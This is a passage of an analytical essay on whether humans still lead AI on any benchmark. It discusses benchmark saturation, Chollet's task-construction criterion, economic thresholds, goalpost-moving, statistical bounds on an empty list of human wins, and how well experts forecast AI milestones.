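| ARC-AGI-3 | Median finisher among about ten players | First try at each game | July 2026 | September 2026 | Whether models may keep their reasoning |
| Forecasting | Ten professionals combined | Same questions as the bots | Mid-2025 | Near tie in 2026 | Whether a near tie means equality |
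| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | Whole paid projects | Continues | – | Freelancers' own work sets the standard |
| Humanity's First Exam | Individual raters | One attempt per question | None at launch | – | Whether a panel would still lead on the variants |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Twenty people | Free-text answers | Continues | – | Whose social judgments are correct |
| Robot soccer | World Cup champions | Official rules | Continues | – | How fast and heavy robots may be |

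Most of the disputes are about the people or the conditions rather than how well the AI did. Researchers can rerun a model whenever they like, but they usually measure people only once.

The time between the last clear human lead and a clear AI lead has shrunk from about ten years in chess to about two months on ARC-AGI-3. AI progress has sped up, but so has testing. Researchers can test a new model on a benchmark within days of its release, whereas a match against a champion could take years to arrange.

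The cases also differ in how people chose the tasks. Nobody invented chess to separate people from machines. Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam kept questions that models got wrong, while ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Sixth Sense kept tasks that people could solve. Human leads on such tests are partly due to this selection, so it is stronger evidence when AI overtakes people on one of them.

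### Three meanings of "last"

A headline announcing that AI had passed people on "the last benchmark" could mean three different things.

A last human-held benchmark could mean the last of today's benchmarks on which people outperform AI. People still lead on some of them, and one day may lead on only one, then none. This meaning is the easiest to check.

"The last human-held benchmark" could mean the last one that anyone can construct. After that, researchers would not find a fair test on which people beat AI, however long they searched.

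The last human-held benchmark could also mean the last one that matters for some purpose. An accounting firm doesn't care whether people are better at telling the wind direction from a picture of a flag. For the firm, the last benchmark is the one that covers the last part of an accountant's job that people still do better than AI.

People could lose every individual comparison with AI and still be worth employing if a person with an AI did better than the AI alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, note that researchers conventionally call a problem solved when an AI working alone beats the human baseline, and they want more tests of people and AI working together. The evidence on whether working together helps is mixed. They cite one study in which people and AI together assessed medical evidence better than either did alone, and another in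 which an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust.

Price can also change the answer. Monperrus, a software researcher, proposes asking which tasks people are still "AI-competitive" at, meaning at least as good as the best available AI. He argues that someone who skims a 40-page report and finds the main point in ten minutes may be cheaper than an AI that reads all of it. He doesn't measure this, and Mercor's accountants cost about 50 times as much as the model per criterion met. But AI was more expensive than people on ARC-AGI-3, so people can be cheaper even when their work is worse.

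A human lead in one domain may offer no protection against the dangers of AI in another. An AI that counts badly could still help someone build a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of such dangers assess a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

### Why today's list keeps changing

Models saturate most benchmarks within months, and very good ones within a year or two, according to the host of an Epoch AI podcast. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, cites GPQA as a durable benchmark. It appeared in late 2023, and he thinks models saturated it only in the winter of 2025.

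Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski developed a benchmark called MirrorCode that was meant to be very hard. An AI system has to write a program that behaves identically to an existing one. It can read the original's documentation and run it, but can't see its source code. Before the benchmark was released, models could already reproduce a program of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

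Researchers build new tests from current AI failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam's three-week hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

With tests arriving and falling like this, the list could become empty many times. Suppose researchers publish one new human-held benchmark a month, at random times, and people keep their lead on each for an average of three months. The average number of human-held benchmarks is then 1 × 3 = 3, but the actual number varies, and the chance that it is zero at any moment is

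e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

The list would become empty about once every 20 months and stay empty for a month on average. Each time, somebody could truthfully announce that humans had lost their last benchmark. The list would also become empty if researchers stopped making new tests, even though AI might still be worse than people at many things.

Old tests also drop out of use. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Retiring benchmarks makes sense for comparing models, but the tests still in use tend to overstate the human lead, because people stop running the ones that AI has mastered.

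How many benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use an index,

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap. They class a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7. Because test sizes vary so much, they calculate the error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the two models score 96% and 92%. The index is 0.75, so the test counts as saturated. With the error calculated from all 400 questions, it would be 0.003, and the test would be among the least saturated.

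Akhtar and colleagues tested how this choice affected the results for all 60 benchmarks. The ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. Their finding that 29 of the 60 are saturated is therefore much less secure than their ranking.

They also found that 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Still, privacy can only stop models from memorizing the questions, so a model that gets better at the subject will saturate a private test too.

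People can also regain ground without improving. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released a different version the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and no more than 3% on the new ARC-AGI-2. The human lead over OpenAI's best tested model had grown because both the model and the test had changed.

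News of a human lead can also become outdated quickly. Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reported on First Proof in June 2026. Less than three months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Chollet's proposal

François Chollet's proposal doesn't rely on a fixed list. When ARC Prize announced the o3 preview's results in December 2024, he wrote that we will know general intelligence has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His criterion covers any benchmark that someone can construct, but only if ordinary people find its tasks easy, so AI could meet it while people still lead on tasks that take years of training.

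The proposal has an advantage over a scorecard because developers can train a model on a published list of tasks, but not specifically on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The hackathon for Humanity's First Exam is close to a trial of the idea. If a well-funded search like that found nothing year after year, this would be much better evidence than a high score on any one test.

#### Tasks that favor people by definition

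Some tasks are easy for people but impossible for AI, for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose a court needs a human witness who can swear an oath. Almost anyone who was in the room could do it. An AI could have a perfect recording and describe the event more accurately, but it still wouldn't be a human witness. If such tasks count as part of the test for general intelligence, no AI can ever pass it.

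In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) deal with this problem by telling survey respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. To help apply the same rule elsewhere, we can ask whether judges would accept the AI's work if they didn't know who had done it. If they would, the AI has the ability and lacks only the status, but if they would still reject the work, the task is a fair counterexample.

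The check is harder to apply to work such as comforting a dying patient, because being human may be part of what the patient needs. AI can also outperform people at some tasks that seem to favor people by definition, such as convincing a judge that you are human. In 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

#### The limits of the search

Failing to find a task that humans still do better than AI doesn't prove that none exists. In 2021, probably no Go expert knew a way for an amateur to beat the best programs. The ring attack already worked, but nobody had thought of it until a computer with unlimited access to the program found it. A serious search would therefore need automated methods and unlimited access to the AI system, as well as clever people.

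A new task is sometimes easy to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argued in May that one traditional kind of test was obsolete: text questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer better than AI within hours. But at a staff retreat, Epoch AI's researchers laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. Top models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour.

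The opposite problem is that searchers might always find some task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Optical illusions fool people, and an AI could probably produce endless puzzles that are easy for AI and hard for us, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. An AI with a few strange blind spots might deserve the same tolerance, so it seems too strict to require that nobody can create a task that is hard only for AI. Requiring such tasks to be rare and unimportant would be more reasonable, though harder to check.

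"Easy" also needs a definition fixed in advance, such as 90% of adults succeeding within ten minutes. As AI improves, searchers have to look among harder tasks, and without such a rule they could continue into tasks that many people can't do. Most of the recorded attempts at ARC-AGI-3's public games already ended in failure.

### The economy as the test, or no threshold at all

Some people would ignore puzzles and look at the economy. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than followed. GDPval was meant to provide early signs of automation, but Adamczewski doesn't think its scores have matched productivity statistics. On this view, AI will have caught up when employers replace people with it on a large scale, whatever its benchmark scores.

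Companies can't train their AI specifically to pass an economic test. But economic data arrive late and reflect price, law and habit as well as ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because regulation slows adoption from one city to the next. If regulators permanently banned AI from a profession, the economic test would never show that AI could do the work.

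Burnham replies that benchmarks correctly indicated the main point, that AI was becoming important, and that investment and revenue have since grown enormously. He blames some of the disappointment on careless reading of the scores. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary documents and a clear request, so a high score shows that AI can do self-contained assignments, not that it can replace the person who receives them.

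Experts' forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap, but think the wording may be responsible. A forecast for "human-level AI" is hard to use without knowing which question the experts answered.

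Adamczewski doubts that any threshold exists. He doesn't find the term AGI useful, because AI's abilities are so uneven and AI could transform society before it can do everything people can. He would rather choose the abilities that matter and test each one. The dates in the table support his view. AI took the lead in chess in the 1990s and still hasn't taken it in several other cases, and no date in between stands out as the moment when AI caught up.

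Still, contracts and laws sometimes need a threshold, as Microsoft and OpenAI found. Drafters can set one for a particular purpose, just as countries set a voting age without believing that people mature overnight, but it would be a mistake to treat that threshold as a discovery about intelligence.

### Moving goalposts

Each time AI passes a test, someone says that the test didn't measure real intelligence. Critics call this moving the goalposts. In a Scientific American article, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, perhaps even superhuman.

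Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, gives one reason people change their minds. A computer that beats us at something usually uses a different method, so its success doesn't feel like thinking. He compares this to an airplane, which is faster than Usain Bolt but isn't "really running".

The best reply to the charge is that a test often stands in for something broader. Winning at chess was good evidence of general intelligence only if a machine without general intelligence couldn't do it, and Deep Blue showed that one could. People who then stopped using chess as a test weren't being dishonest, because they had learned something about chess.

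Burnham's harder example is the Winograd schema, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big." A high score on such sentences was once on a list of signs that AGI had arrived. Language models reached it, and the world didn't change overnight. But Burnham thinks the sign was partly right, because a computer that can use ordinary language is a major technology even if it can't reason well. In this case, people who dismissed the test altogether may have moved the goalposts too far.

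A fair way to judge an accusation is to check what the person said beforehand. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, the host asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that language models were on track to AGI. Chollet doubted that one would reach that score. He added that if one did, the method would matter, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. Six months later, the o3 preview scored 87.5%.

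Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI. He said it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95%. The released model scored no more than 3%, which is consistent with his prediction, though he had tested a different version. He seems to have been wrong to doubt that a language model would score 80%, at least if o3 counts as one, but he had stated his condition in advance and did not change it after the result.

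But that condition was vague. Almost any success might be due to practice on something similar, and OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. To be fair, a skeptic should specify before seeing the score how much practice is too much.

### What an empty list would support

Suppose researchers draw 300 tasks at random from everything people do, and people win none of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of all tasks that people would win is then 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the true share were higher, the chance of seeing no wins in 300 tasks would be below 5%. For n tasks without a win, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

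An employer who needed AI to do an entire job would want a bound much lower than 1%. If people won 1% of tasks, a job made up of 100 randomly drawn tasks would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Reducing the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 test tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks came from ten benchmarks, and people either won every task in a benchmark or lost every one, the researchers would in effect have only ten observations, and the upper bound would be 26%.

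Real benchmarks are not random samples, and the bias can go either way. They leave out many tasks that take months, need a body or have no clear score. If half of all human tasks could never appear in a benchmark, people might lead on all of those, and the true upper bound on the share of tasks where people lead would be about 50.5% instead of 1%. Newman argues that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. If he is right, the missing tasks are the ones on which people are most likely to lead.

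On the other hand, researchers look for tasks that AI fails. Suppose a task that people would win is ten times as likely as any other to enter a benchmark. If people still won none of 300, the upper bound on the share of tasks they would win, among those that could have entered, would fall to about 0.1%. If researchers had really tried to find counterexamples, an empty list of human wins would therefore be strong evidence about the tasks they can test, but weak evidence about everything else.

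The result would also depend on which people took part. Newman would call an AI superhuman on an exam only if no single person on earth could do better, even after careful preparation. To apply that standard to 300 tasks, researchers would have to find the best person in the world at each one.

Burnham suggests that researchers could learn about untested tasks by keeping secret benchmarks in unrelated areas, such as routine office work and new video games, and checking whether scores rise together. If they did, improvement in one area would be some evidence of improvement in others. He admits that this could mislead, because a developer might happen to buy training material that resembled one of the secret tests.

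Benchmarking would continue even if people no longer led on any benchmark. Tests of how fast a program can run don't depend on people being ahead, and neither does Epoch AI's list of unsolved mathematics problems. Researchers could still compare AI systems with each other, but the scores would no longer show how far any system was from human performance.

### Which tasks experts expected to fall last

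*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones. The 2023 survey covered a larger group and 39 tasks. The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance that a leading laboratory could do each one.

| Task | Survey | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
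| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Full marks at the school-level Olympiad in 2026 |
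| Routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2016 | 2060 | Solved open problems in 2026, but the choosing is largely untested |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | People probably still lead |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 |

The 2023 respondents expected Millennium Prize problems to be the last of 39 tasks AI would master, ten years after house wiring. AI solved one about three years later. In November, Kelly and colleagues also listed a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the recent advances of language models. The hypothesis is a broader version of another prize problem, and Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs.

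The researchers' choice of occupations looks just as doubtful. When asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, 91 of them named one in computing or mathematics, the most common category, and 77 named one in science. AI has advanced especially quickly on measurable tasks in these fields, though the researchers may have been thinking of everything a colleague does, including the parts that benchmarks miss. They may also notice more difficulties in a job they know well than in someone else's.

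The early part of the 2016 order was more accurate. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, about as many as the experts had expected. Their forecasts had an average squared error of 0.21, where lower is better. Randomly shuffling their dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea which tasks would come first. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

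Some of the misses in games, such as Angry Birds, may have happened because nobody with enough money was interested in the game. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had publicly done.

Experts can also be wrong about what AI can already do. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, found that when a new group answered the survey in 2022, they often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. A list of what people still do best that is based on expert opinion may therefore be out of date when it is published.

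More recent forecasts about mathematics were cautious too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Aigazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel answered in August and September 2025, about a year before the Navier–Stokes solution. A 20% chance by the end of 2030, spread evenly, is about 4% a year. Events that unlikely do happen, so one miss proves little, but the earlier surveys had missed in the same direction.

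The respondents seem to have ranked tasks roughly by how much training a person needs, though Moravec's paradox had been a reason not to since 1988. It would have been better to rank them by whether a computer can check the answer. By that standard, AI should match human performance early in mathematics and programming, and late in work whose quality is slow or difficult to judge.

In early 2025, Newman listed running a company and raising a child among the things nobody would ask an AI to do, even if a machine could handle the physical side. Tasks like these could plausibly be the last where humans lead, but they would make poor benchmarks. No ethics board would approve a fair test of child-rearing, and the test would take about twenty years, by which time the AI being tested would be long out of date.
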